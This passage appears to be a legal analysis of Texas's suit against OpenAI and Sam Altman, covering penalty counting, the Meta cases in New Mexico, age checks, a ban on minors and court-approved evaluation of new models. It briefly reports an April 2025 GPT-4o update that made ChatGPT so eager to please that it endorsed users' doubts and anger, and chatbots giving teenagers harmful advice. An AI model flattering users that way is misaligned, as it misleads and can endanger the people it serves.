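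Texas can argue that courts have long had the power to take profits from wrongdoers and that the DTPA doesn't remove it. The state has made similar requests before, asking in another recent technology case for "a return of revenue derived from allegedly unlawful conduct", according to Crowell & Moring. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the award would naturally be limited to OpenAI's gains from deceiving people in Texas, a small part of its worldwide business.

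### What counts as one violation

The DTPA sets a civil penalty for each violation but does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI made 50 false statements about safety, offered ChatGPT in Texas for 1,000 days while those statements were circulating, and had one million users in the state. The number of violations could be 50, 1,000 or one million, depending on whether a court counts statements, days or users.

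| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each day of offering the product | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Each Texas user | 1 million | $10 billion |
| Each statement, once for every user it reached | 50 million | $500 billion |

OpenAI's conduct is identical in every row, but the last maximum is a million times the first.

OpenAI will want the court to count violations by statement rather than by reader. The DTPA forbids deceptive "acts or practices", and publishing an advertisement is one act however many people read it. Jurors must already consider the extent of a violation, including the size of the audience, when they set a penalty of up to $10,000. Counting each reader as a separate violation would therefore punish the company twice for the size of its audience.

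Texas can answer that if violations were counted by statement, the maximum penalty for telling one lie to 30 million people would be $10,000, which wouldn't deter any large company. It can also point out that the DTPA requires private consumers, but not the state, to show that they relied on most kinds of deceptive statement. This supports the attorney general's position, described by Bracewell and Syed, that penalties don't depend on anyone having been misled, but it doesn't settle how many violations a statement produces.

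Other Texas laws are clearer about how penalties multiply. The Water Code, which covers pollution, counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The state's AI law, chapter 552, sets a daily penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 for continuing violations. OpenAI could argue that the legislature multiplies penalties explicitly when it wants to, and did not do so in the DTPA. Texas could argue that the legislature left the choice to judges and juries.

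### How New Mexico counted Meta's violations

New Mexico won two cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2026. Both relied on the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Both cases reached large totals by basing the number of violations on the number of people.

New Mexico's child safety case against Meta ended in a $375 million verdict in March. Jurors found 37,500 violations on each of two counts and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). The state had wanted more than $2 billion, which it calculated by multiplying Meta's 208,700 teenage users in New Mexico by $5,000 for each of the two counts. A juror said the jury had compromised on how many teenagers were affected but chosen the highest penalty for each,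 according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

The privacy case involved far more violations. It concerned what Facebook told users about their data before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained information from tens of millions of profiles. In September a jury decided that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Those 26 statements were counted as 43,899,725 violations.

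EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026) explains the rule behind the multiplication. Jurors could count one violation for each New Mexican a statement was reasonably expected to reach, and the state did not have to prove that any of them saw or believed it. On average, each statement accounted for about 1.7 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people.

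At the maximum rate of $5,000 each, penalties for the violations came to almost $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that Judge Francis Mathew found that rate justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed a limit of $3.45 billion. The judge noted that Facebook kept making promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Texas will look for similar evidence at OpenAI.

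Meta says it will appeal, and a higher court could reject the counting rule. The case doesn't bind judges in Texas. But if a Texas court copied the rule, the maximum penalties could be even larger, because Texas has about 15 times as many people and twice the maximum penalty per violation. If 26 false statements by OpenAI had each been likely to reach 20 million Texans, the maximum would be $5.2 trillion, more than three times the value Texas gives for the company. No court would order OpenAI to pay that, so the jury's count would matter little and the judge would in effect choose the penalty, as Mathew did.

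New Mexico's case also shows that a jury may treat similar claims differently. Schuettler (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that jurors rejected the state's accusation that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Texas makes a similar accusation when it says OpenAI misrepresented its safeguards. Unlike a promise to keep data private, which is either true or false in a given case, a promise to reduce harmful material can be honest even if some of it gets through.

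### The limit on excessive fines

The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this ban applies to states. The Texas constitution also forbids excessive fines.

The main test comes from *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. Taking the money abroad was legal and his only crime was failing to report it, so the Supreme Court ruled that losing the full sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. A court therefore compares the payment with the gravity of the offence, and gives weight to the legislature's view of the right punishment.

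Meta invoked this limit in New Mexico. Hendricks reported that Meta's lawyer argued that a massive fine would violate the state and federal constitutions, and that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to take three or four years, may produce the first important ruling on whether a state can multiply a penalty by the size of an audience.

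OpenAI could make the same argument, but Texas is relying on deaths, which are much graver than misused data. A large penalty would be easier to defend if the state proved that false safety claims contributed to those deaths. If Texas proves only that OpenAI exaggerated in its advertising, a penalty of billions would be vulnerable to challenge. The legislature approved the $10,000 rate, but a court would be responsible for any count of violations based on everyone who might have heard a statement.

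Mealey's (2018) reported that the Texas Supreme Court upheld civil penalties in *State v. Morello*, a groundwater pollution case, rejecting a constitutional challenge and finding that the penalties did not give the state a double recovery. The case concerned one contaminated site, so it offers little guidance on a penalty of billions of dollars, but it is much more important for the claim against Sam Altman.

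### When an executive pays for a company's violation

Executives and owners don't normally have to pay a company's debts, but they are responsible for their own wrongs, even those they commit at work. Texas must therefore connect Altman to particular violations, not just show that he runs OpenAI.

Bernard Morello was the only member of a limited liability company that owned a polluted property. The company had to maintain and monitor a groundwater cleanup system but didn't. Texas sued Morello himself for civil penalties. An appeals court sided with him because the state had not shown the kind of "tortious or fraudulent" act that makes company officers personally liable.

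The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2018. Miller (2018) explains in *Texas Supreme Court Holds Member/Manager of an LLC Personally Liable* that the court accepted that the law generally protects members of such companies, but held Morello liable because of the Water Code's language and his own actions. It made no difference whether he was acting as the company's agent. According to the law firm Brach Eichler in *Corporate Officers Held Individually Liable for Violation of Environmental Regulation* (2018), the ruling requires that the rule apply to a "person" and that the officer personally took part in the conduct.

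Texas can easily meet the first condition. Section 17.47 allows a suit against "any person", and the DTPA's definition of a person includes individuals. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court also held that a home builder's salesman could be personally liable under the DTPA for misdescribing the lots he was selling, even though he was working for the builder.

The main dispute will be over whether Altman personally took part in the alleged violations. Texas's strongest claims against him concern his own statements. If he told the public that ChatGPT had a protection for teenagers which it lacked, his position would resemble the salesman's. Claims about weak age checks or addictive features are harder to prove against him because OpenAI has many managers and engineers who could have made those decisions, whereas Morello was the sole member of a small company. Florida accuses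 Altman of approving harmful features as well as promoting ChatGPT as safe, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Texas would need emails, meeting records or testimony to prove anything similar.

Altman has several likely defences. He could say that others made the decisions, or that his remarks were opinions and predictions, which are hard to prove false. He could argue that an interview about the future of AI isn't part of "trade or commerce", although Texas would reply that a chief executive's interviews help sell the product. He may also dispute a Texas court's jurisdiction over him.

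The petition opens with Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, but the remark is weaker evidence than its placement suggests. He made it seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Texas can use it to show that he understood the dangers of AI, but because he spoke publicly, it does little to show that he hid them. The state would have to contrast the remark with later false assurances about ChatGPT.

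If Texas wins, how the court counts violations will matter as much for Altman as for OpenAI. Twenty false statements would expose him to $200,000 in penalties if the court counted each statement as a violation, and to billions if it counted each person who heard them. Jurors would have to consider how a penalty would affect his finances, and OpenAI might reimburse him. In the Meta privacy case, many of the 26 statements came from chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, but the judge ordered the company to pay.

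### What would deter OpenAI

Texas has won some of the largest settlements by a single state. ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025) cites Meta's agreement in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over its capture of biometric data, such as face scans. Google settled Texas privacy suits for $1.375 billion in May 2025. Meta then agreed to pay Texas more than $1 billion and add protections for children, according to ABC13 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026).

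These sums are small for companies of this size. ChatGPT was bringing in $2 billion a month by spring 2026, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. At that rate, it would cover the payments as follows:

| Payment | Amount | Time for ChatGPT to bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta to New Mexico, child safety verdict | $375 million | 6 days |
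| Meta to Texas, child safety settlement | Over $1 billion | About 2 weeks |
| Google to Texas, privacy settlement | $1.375 billion | 3 weeks |
| Meta to Texas, biometric settlement | $1.4 billion | 3 weeks |
| Meta to New Mexico, privacy judgment | $25 billion | About a year |

A payment of three weeks' revenue is unlikely to change how a company develops its main product. Suppose releasing a model six months early would earn OpenAI $5 billion, and the company saw a one in five chance of paying $1.4 billion for it later. The expected cost would be $280 million, so the early release would still look profitable.

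Meta's investors have reacted calmly. Its shares rose 5% in after-hours trading following the $375 million verdict, WTOP reported. By August the judgments in that case had reached $942 million, compared with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). New Mexico's lawyers argued in the privacy case that Meta would change only if a penalty affected its share price. The shares rose 2% after the $25 billion order, according to Schuettler. The rise doesn't prove the penalty was too low, since Meta was due to report earnings that day and investors may expect an appeals court to reduce the award. A $25 billion penalty would be a greater burden for OpenAI than for Meta, which had over $200 billion in revenue in 2025.

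Texas has a good deal of bargaining power because a judgment can be much larger than a settlement. Hendricks reported that Meta paid 46 states and two territories a total of $459 million in the summer of 2026, while New Mexico refused to join the settlement and won $25 billion a few months later. That judgment grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. OpenAI now has to consider that a Collin County jury might count violations the way the New Mexico jury did.

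Texas could use that risk to get terms it might not win in court. In a settlement, OpenAI could agree to let an outsider review new models in exchange for a smaller payment, and no court would have to decide whether "prevent" in section 17.47 covers such a requirement. The penalty claims may therefore do more to bring about some form of outside review than the request for the approval rule.

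## Barring minors from ChatGPT

Texas asks the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to anyone under 18 in the state. It also wants adequate age checks, and it accuses the company of giving parents too little control. A judge could order age checks or parental controls without banning minors, and the law gives those measures more support than a ban.

Under the ban, a 16-year-old couldn't use ChatGPT even if her parents and teachers wanted her to. An age check only identifies minors, so OpenAI could still give them a more restricted version, while parental controls leave the decision to the family.

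The SCOPE Act is mainly a parental control law. The Texas Legislature placed it in chapter 509 of the Business and Commerce Code, and most of it applies only to services that meet a three-part definition. Those services must:

- ask people their age before they create an account, and review any later attempt to change it
- limit the data they collect from a "known minor", and not sell that data, show the minor targeted advertising or accept purchases, unless a parent allows it
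- verify the identity of anyone who claims to be a minor's parent, and that person's relationship to the minor
- give verified parents tools to control the minor's settings and to monitor and limit the time spent on the service

A user counts as a known minor if they register an age under 18 or a parent reports that they are a minor. The service does not have to check the age a user gives, which weakens Texas's complaint about the paid version of ChatGPT. The complaint that the free version has no age check at all is stronger. But the duty to ask for a user's age arises only when someone creates an account, and OpenAI has let people use a basic version without an account since 2024.

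Texas's complaint that OpenAI doesn't verify parents matches the Act most closely, because the Act plainly requires covered services to verify them. Texas also considers ChatGPT's tools for supervising teenagers inadequate, according to Radar Digital.

None of these duties supports a ban. The rules on known minors would have no purpose if minors couldn't use the services, and the Act even lets parents relax some of the limits. A breach of the Act counts as a deceptive practice under the DTPA, so a judge could use section 17.47 to stop it, but an order requiring OpenAI to ask for ages and verify parents would be enough. To justify a ban, Texas has to rely on its first count and argue that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe for children. OpenAI could reply that it can end that deception by describing the risks honestly.

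In similar cases against Snap and Discord, Texas sought milder remedies than it seeks against OpenAI, even though both services let strangers contact children, which ChatGPT mostly does not. It asked for stronger parental verification and oversight tools from Snap, according to FOX 4's *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations*. Against Discord, it sought age verification under the SCOPE Act, and the first restraining order required safer default settings for Texas accounts, the National Law Review reported.

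### Whether the Act covers ChatGPT

To meet the Act's definition, a service must be one that "connects users in a manner that allows users to socially interact with other users". It must also let a user create a "public or semi-public profile" for signing in and using it, and let users post content that others can see, for example on a message board, in a chat room or in a feed.

A private conversation with ChatGPT meets none of the three parts, because the user is talking to software and nobody else can see the exchange. Texas would have to rely on ChatGPT's other features.

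Group chats are Texas's best evidence. OpenAI introduced them in November 2025, letting up to 20 people share a conversation with one another and ChatGPT. People who join set up a short profile with a name, username and photo. They can interact socially and read one another's messages, so a group chat looks a lot like a chat room. OpenAI could still dispute the second part of the definition, because people sign in to ChatGPT with an ordinary account and create the group profile later. Users can also publish a conversation through a link, which lets others read it but doesn't connect people socially.

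The bill's history helps Texas somewhat. An earlier draft, published by the Texas Legislature, covered only services with "a primary function" of connecting users. The Legislature removed those words before it passed the Act. Texas can argue that legislators meant to cover services whose social features are secondary, as ChatGPT's are.

But the final Act also has an exemption that fits ChatGPT fairly well. It excludes a service that mainly provides "content primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider" and has only incidental chat or comment features. OpenAI's model generates ChatGPT's answers, and most people use the product to get them, so OpenAI could argue that group chats are incidental.

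This argument would hurt OpenAI elsewhere in the case. If OpenAI tells the judge that it generates ChatGPT's answers, it can hardly deny responsibility for them later. Texas would quote the statement when it argues that ChatGPT's false claims about having feelings are OpenAI's own.

Paxton's office reads the Act more broadly. When it opened investigations into Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, and fourteen other companies, it said that the protections of the SCOPE Act and a state privacy law extend to minors' use of AI products. A judge would have to test that reading against the three-part definition. Even if Texas won on this point, OpenAI could probably avoid most of the Act by switching off group chats in the state.

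Section 509.057 of the Act has a wider scope and applies to any digital service that knowingly distributes material "more than one-third of which is harmful material or obscene". Such a service must verify that its users are adults and turn away anyone who isn't. This is the only part of the Act that excludes minors, so it looks like the natural basis for the ban Texas wants.

ChatGPT almost certainly doesn't meet the Act's threshold, which requires more than a third of its output to be "harmful material." The Act uses the Texas Penal Code's definition of that term, which is sexual material that is obscene for minors. Advice on suicide, drugs or violence doesn't count, however dangerous it is. People use ChatGPT largely for writing, research, programming and schoolwork.

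### What the federal courts have blocked

Technology companies and students challenged the Act in two federal lawsuits in 2024. A trial judge in Austin blocked one part of it in August 2024, just before it took effect, and more parts in February 2025. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted most of those blocks.

| Rule in the SCOPE Act | Trial court | Fifth Circuit, July 2026 |
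|---|---|---|
| Filter harmful content for known minors | Blocked in both cases | Block remains in the companies' case |
| No targeted advertising to known minors | Blocked in 2025 | Block lifted |
| Reasonable efforts to stop advertisers promoting unlawful products to minors | Blocked in 2025 | Block lifted |
| Age verification where over a third of material is sexual | Blocked in 2025 | Block lifted |
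| Asking users their age | Not blocked | Not at issue |

The appeals court lifted the blocks on the advertising rules because the students and their co-plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to be harmed by a law that regulates companies. It lifted the block on age verification because the Supreme Court had since upheld a similar Texas law. It did not decide whether the filtering rule violates the First Amendment.

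The filtering rule requires a service to keep known minors away from content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse, which is much the same material as in Texas's complaints about ChatGPT. Writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) held that the rule is preempted by Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. A duty to monitor and remove users' posts treats the service as the publisher of those posts, which Section 230 forbids.

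Judge James Ho disagreed, arguing that a platform's choice of which posts to show a child is the platform's own speech. Texas made the same argument when it asked the court in August to reconsider, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026).

The majority's reasoning fits ChatGPT poorly because it protects services that carry other people's words, while OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers. If the Act covered ChatGPT at all, Texas could argue that Section 230 doesn't stop it from enforcing the filtering rule against OpenAI. Two trade groups won the remaining injunction, so OpenAI may also have to establish Section 230 protection for itself.

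The filtering rule requires services to use filters and have people check that the filters work, but it would still not require a ban. A service "may" also hire an outsider to review its filters, so even this strict part of the Act makes outside review optional.

### How age checks work and fail

Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is a minor. Companies use four main kinds and usually combine them because each fails in different ways.

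The easiest way to check age is to ask users when they were born. This takes a few seconds but stops almost no child who wants to get in, since a 14-year-old can type an earlier year of birth.

Age prediction uses information that the company already has. A program learns from accounts whose owners' ages are known, then looks for similar patterns in other accounts. Heavy use after school and questions about tenth-grade chemistry both suggest a teenager. But a chemistry teacher may ask the same questions, and a new account provides little information. The program estimates the probability that a user is a minor, and the company has to choose how high that probability must be before it treats the user as one.

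Face estimation guesses an age from a selfie. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, tested six such programs in 2024. On visa photographs, the best was wrong by about three years on average, and the programs nearly always made larger errors with women's faces than men's. With an error of three years, a program can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can demand further proof of age from anyone who looks younger than, say, 25, but then many young adults must show a document.

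An identity document is the most accurate of the four, because it gives a date of birth. The company must still check that the document is genuine and belongs to the user, usually by comparing its photograph with a selfie. Some adults don't have a current document, and others won't want to attach their legal name to questions about their health or marriage. Anyone who stole the records could learn both the names and the questions.

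Users can get around all four. According to Texas Policy Research, Discord's expert witness warned at the hearings in Collin County that strict rules may push young people to alternate accounts, software that hides their location or less regulated services. If the ban covered only ChatGPT, a teenager in Texas could easily switch to a competing chatbot.

### OpenAI's protections for minors

OpenAI's terms already exclude children under 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The company relied on users to obey those terms until the autumn of 2025, when it began to add stronger protections.

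OpenAI introduced parental controls first, in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious distress. Parents can't routinely read the conversations. Linking only requires the parent or the teenager to send an invitation and the other to accept it, so a teenager could link to an older friend who pretends to be a parent. Texas is describing this gap when it says OpenAI doesn't verify parents.

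The controls also depend on the teenager staying in the linked account. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested them soon after launch and got around them in minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced on ChatGPT in January 2026, partly addresses this weakness. It uses a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the product. People it identifies as minors get a version that limits graphic violence, sexual role-play and extreme dieting content. Adults it misidentifies can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

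OpenAI said in a June 2026 statement about the Florida lawsuit that it also gives the protected version to users when it isn't confident of their age (quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). That should reduce the number of children who get the adult version, but also restrict more adults. The statement didn't include error rates. A judge would need them to decide whether OpenAI's age checks are adequate, and Texas can demand the company's internal figures during the lawsuit.

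In October 2026, Common Sense Media, the nonprofit whose survey Texas cites, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers, according to Bot Mutiny. The rating helps Texas argue that OpenAI overstated its protections. But the rating covers the whole product, and the court would want to see how the reviewers tested ChatGPT and how often the protections failed.

### What prediction errors would mean under a ban

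Suppose ChatGPT had two million users in Texas, 10% of them minors, and OpenAI's predictor caught 90% of the minors but wrongly flagged 5% of the adults. These figures are invented, but they show why a predictor that seems accurate would cause problems.

The predictor would flag 180,000 of the 200,000 minors, missing 20,000, and would wrongly flag 90,000 of the 1.8 million adults. Adults would therefore make up a third of the 270,000 people flagged. The error rate for adults is only 5%, but there would be nine times as many adults as minors.

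OpenAI could lower the number of missed minors by making the predictor more suspicious, or by checking everyone's documents:

| Method | Minors missed | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor catches 90% of minors and flags 5% of adults | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Stricter setting catches 98% and flags 20% | 4,000 | 360,000 |
| Document check for everyone | Those who cheat the check | 1.8 million |

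The second check also makes errors. If 10% of the 180,000 minors caught in the first row got past a face scan, 18,000 would return to the adult version, bringing the number of minors using it to 38,000.

These mistakes would matter more under a ban than they do under OpenAI's present system. An adult whom the predictor wrongly flags now gets a more cautious ChatGPT, but under a ban they would lose access until they proved their age. Each minor the predictor missed could be a breach of a court order rather than just a fault in a safety feature. OpenAI would therefore have a strong reason to choose the option in the last row of the table and demand documents from every Texan user, including those who now use ChatGPT without an account.

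### Evidence on harm and benefit

Texas's best evidence of harm comes from individual cases, but its most prominent examples only weakly support a ban on minors. According to press accounts, Sam Nelson was 19 when he died, Phoenix Ikner was 20 at the time of the Florida State shooting, and Jesse Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack. Van Rootselaar may have started using ChatGPT earlier, but a ban on users under 18 would still have let Nelson and Ikner use it in the months before the deaths.

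Other evidence does concern younger teenagers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, have sued OpenAI over his suicide in April 2025. He had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The test shows that a determined child could have got dangerous advice, but not how often children did. It was done before OpenAI introduced age prediction.

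Many teenagers, however, use ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 26% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used it for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before. Its 2025 survey found that 64% used AI chatbots of some kind. These figures show how much use a ban would cover, though they don't prove that ChatGPT benefits teenagers. If most conversations are about schoolwork, the state would stop much harmless activity to prevent a smaller number of dangerous conversations.

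Some of the sensitive conversations may also help minors. A teenager who is afraid to tell a parent about abuse or an eating disorder might ask a chatbot first. A good answer would direct them to someone who can help, but a bad one could delay that or make things worse. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger from stories about individual users. They would need to compare similar teenagers with and without access.

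### Minors' right to receive speech

The First Amendment limits court orders as well as statutes. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is disputed, but if courts treat them as speech, minors in Texas have some right to receive them.

The strongest precedent against the ban is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had forbidden shops to sell or rent violent video games to minors, and the Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states may protect children from harm but have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". States have long been able to keep sexual material from minors, but the Court refused to create a similar exception for violence.

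The Court found the psychological studies California relied on unconvincing. They showed a correlation between violent games and small increases in aggression but did not prove that the games caused it, and some found similar effects from cartoons. Texas would face the same demand for proof, although a chatbot that discusses a particular child's suicide plan poses a more direct danger than a game. Texas could also argue that a chatbot, unlike a video game, answers a child's questions and pretends to be a friend.

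*Brown* is also a problem for Texas because the ban would override parents. The Court objected that California's law imposed the state's view of what parents should want, including on parents who didn't mind the games. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the Constitution doesn't protect a right to speak to children without going through their parents, but his reasoning gives little support to a ban that applies even when parents approve.

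Texas's best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which Justice Thomas wrote for a six-justice majority. The case concerned a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see that material, and the challengers argued that making them identify themselves would deter them. The majority answered that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore require proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

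That reasoning starts from the state's power to keep the material from minors. It would support an order to verify a user's age before ChatGPT writes sexual content. It doesn't obviously support an age check before ChatGPT explains photosynthesis, because Texas has no recognised power to keep that information from children. A ban on minors is even harder to fit within the ruling, because it would keep them from everything ChatGPT can write and not just the one kind of material covered by the law in *Free Speech Coalition*.

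A challenge to another Texas law, the App Store Accountability Act, is testing how far the ruling goes. The Act requires people to prove their age before they download an app, and minors to get a parent's consent. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked it in December 2025, finding that it restricts "a vast universe of speech". In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it during the appeal but gave no reasons, according to *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block, and Paxton replied that they hadn't shown the law would harm them, according to *Texas AG* (Mealey's, 2026).

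If the app store law survives, Texas will have a much better case for ordering age checks on a general-purpose tool. The ban would still need more support, because that law lets a minor download any app that a parent allows.

Texas can also argue that the ban would remedy one company's proven misconduct rather than regulate what children may read. Minors could still use libraries, search engines and other chatbots. That access makes the ban less of a burden on their rights but also less useful, since a teenager who wanted advice about drugs could ask a competitor's chatbot.

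The Supreme Court is also suspicious of injunctions that restrict speech. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protesters outside an abortion clinic, it held that such an order must "burden no more speech than necessary" to serve an important public interest. OpenAI would argue that a total ban isn't necessary because it already has a protected version for teenagers. Texas would have to show that the protected version doesn't work and that the court couldn't order OpenAI to fix it.

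### Bans on part of a service

Character.AI has tried a narrower ban. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with its characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age prediction with checks by outside firms.

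Character.AI's ban helps Texas show that a chatbot company can exclude minors from its main product. But the company acted voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether the ban was constitutional. Its users came mostly for role-play and companionship, and few needed it for homework. The company also barred minors from only one activity and left the rest of the service open to them, while Texas wants minors off ChatGPT entirely.

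In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred minors from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could amount to a total ban, because no company can promise that a chatbot will never produce a harmful answer. He signed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Operators must also take measures against sexual content.

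A Texas judge could similarly bar OpenAI from letting ChatGPT act as a minor's romantic partner or close friend, while still allowing it to help with schoolwork. OpenAI already restricts some role-play for users it identifies as minors, so the order would partly turn the company's own policy into an enforceable duty. The boundary would be hard to define. A student who asks for help with an essay about loneliness may go on to talk about being lonely, and the judge would have to specify when ChatGPT must stop.

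The Discord injunction offers a model for ChatGPT's age checks. According to Texas Policy Research, Discord may use any commercially reasonable method, must send the state confidential progress reports every 30 days until it finishes, and can ask for more time if it is making a good-faith effort. Similar terms would require OpenAI to run a competent system without treating every failure to identify a 17-year-old as a breach.

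## Approval of new models before release: what the order would require

The approval rule would affect every ChatGPT user in Texas, including adults. Under the petition's clause, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Texans would get no new AI model until an independent evaluator, "approved by the Court, has reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release". Under this wording, the judge would approve the evaluator but would not have to rule on any model.

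The petition's wording would let OpenAI or the state propose a candidate for evaluator, although Klibanoff and other reporters call the evaluator "court-appointed". OpenAI would have reason to propose someone known to be lenient, and the state someone known to be strict. The judge could reject either candidate, but would need to know the field well to tell whether a candidate was lenient or strict.

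The evaluator would have its own reasons to be cautious. It would be named in the news if it approved a model that later gave a teenager fatal advice, whereas nobody could identify the people who would have benefited from a good model it refused.

There are also few candidates. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, expects evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and not to own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of the best-known groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Texas could object that any of them is now too close to OpenAI, and its objection would be strongest against Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and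 that Goodfire declined.

### Approval, testing, audit and monitoring

Outsiders can examine an AI company in several ways, and most of them leave the decision to release a model with the company.

| Form of oversight | What happens | Can it keep a model from users? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An outsider decides whether the company may release the model | Yes |
| Testing | An outsider measures how the model behaves and reports the result | No |
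| Audit | An outsider checks the company's own claims | No |
| Disclosure | The company publishes its tests, rules or incidents | No |
| Monitoring | Someone watches what a released model does in use | Only by withdrawing it later |

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a typical outside test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported what the model could do and how it misbehaved, but OpenAI could release the model regardless of the result.

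In an audit, an outsider checks the company's argument for mistakes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026, SB 315, that according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) would require frontier developers to undergo third-party audits of whether they keep their own safety commitments. A company that failed such an audit would be embarrassed and perhaps fined, but the bill as described gives the auditor no power over releases.

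Approval systems normally rest on detailed legislation. Federal law on medicines defines a new drug, sets out the evidence a manufacturer must supply, requires the manufacturer to pay a fee and allows an appeal to a federal court if the Food and Drug Administration refuses approval. The agency aims to finish an ordinary review in about ten months. Texas proposes the same kind of power in a single clause. Because Texas law requires injunctions to be specific, a judge would have to work out the missing details before signing the order.

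### What counts as a new model

OpenAI changes ChatGPT constantly but gives only some of the changes a new name. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using, without changing its name. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts and anger. If a "new" model means one with a new name, OpenAI could have released that update in Texas without approval.

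A stricter definition would cover any retraining, including the retraining OpenAI does to fix faults. If OpenAI discovered that ChatGPT was wrongly telling people that two drugs were safe to take together, and corrected the fault overnight, Texans would keep getting the dangerous answer until the evaluator approved the correction. The order would need an exception for urgent repairs, and someone would have to decide which repairs were urgent.

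A system prompt consists of written instructions that OpenAI places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can rewrite it in minutes. A new prompt that tells ChatGPT to be warmer, or to refuse fewer requests, can change its behaviour considerably without any change to the model. Because guardrails include product rules as well as training, the evaluator's approval could be out of date a day after it is given.

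New tools raise a similar problem. A model that can only write text might give someone bad advice about money, but the same model could spend that money if it were connected to their bank account. Adding the connection creates more risk than releasing many new models does, yet OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not released a new model.

OpenAI also offers models to developers, who build them into their own products. A family in Houston might use one through a homework app made in another state, without an OpenAI account. Texas doesn't specify whether such people count as "Texas users". If they don't, OpenAI could keep an unapproved model out of ChatGPT and still supply it to Texans through other companies. If they do, OpenAI would have to police every app that uses its models. OpenAI has also published models that anyone can download and run, and it can't withhold those from one state.

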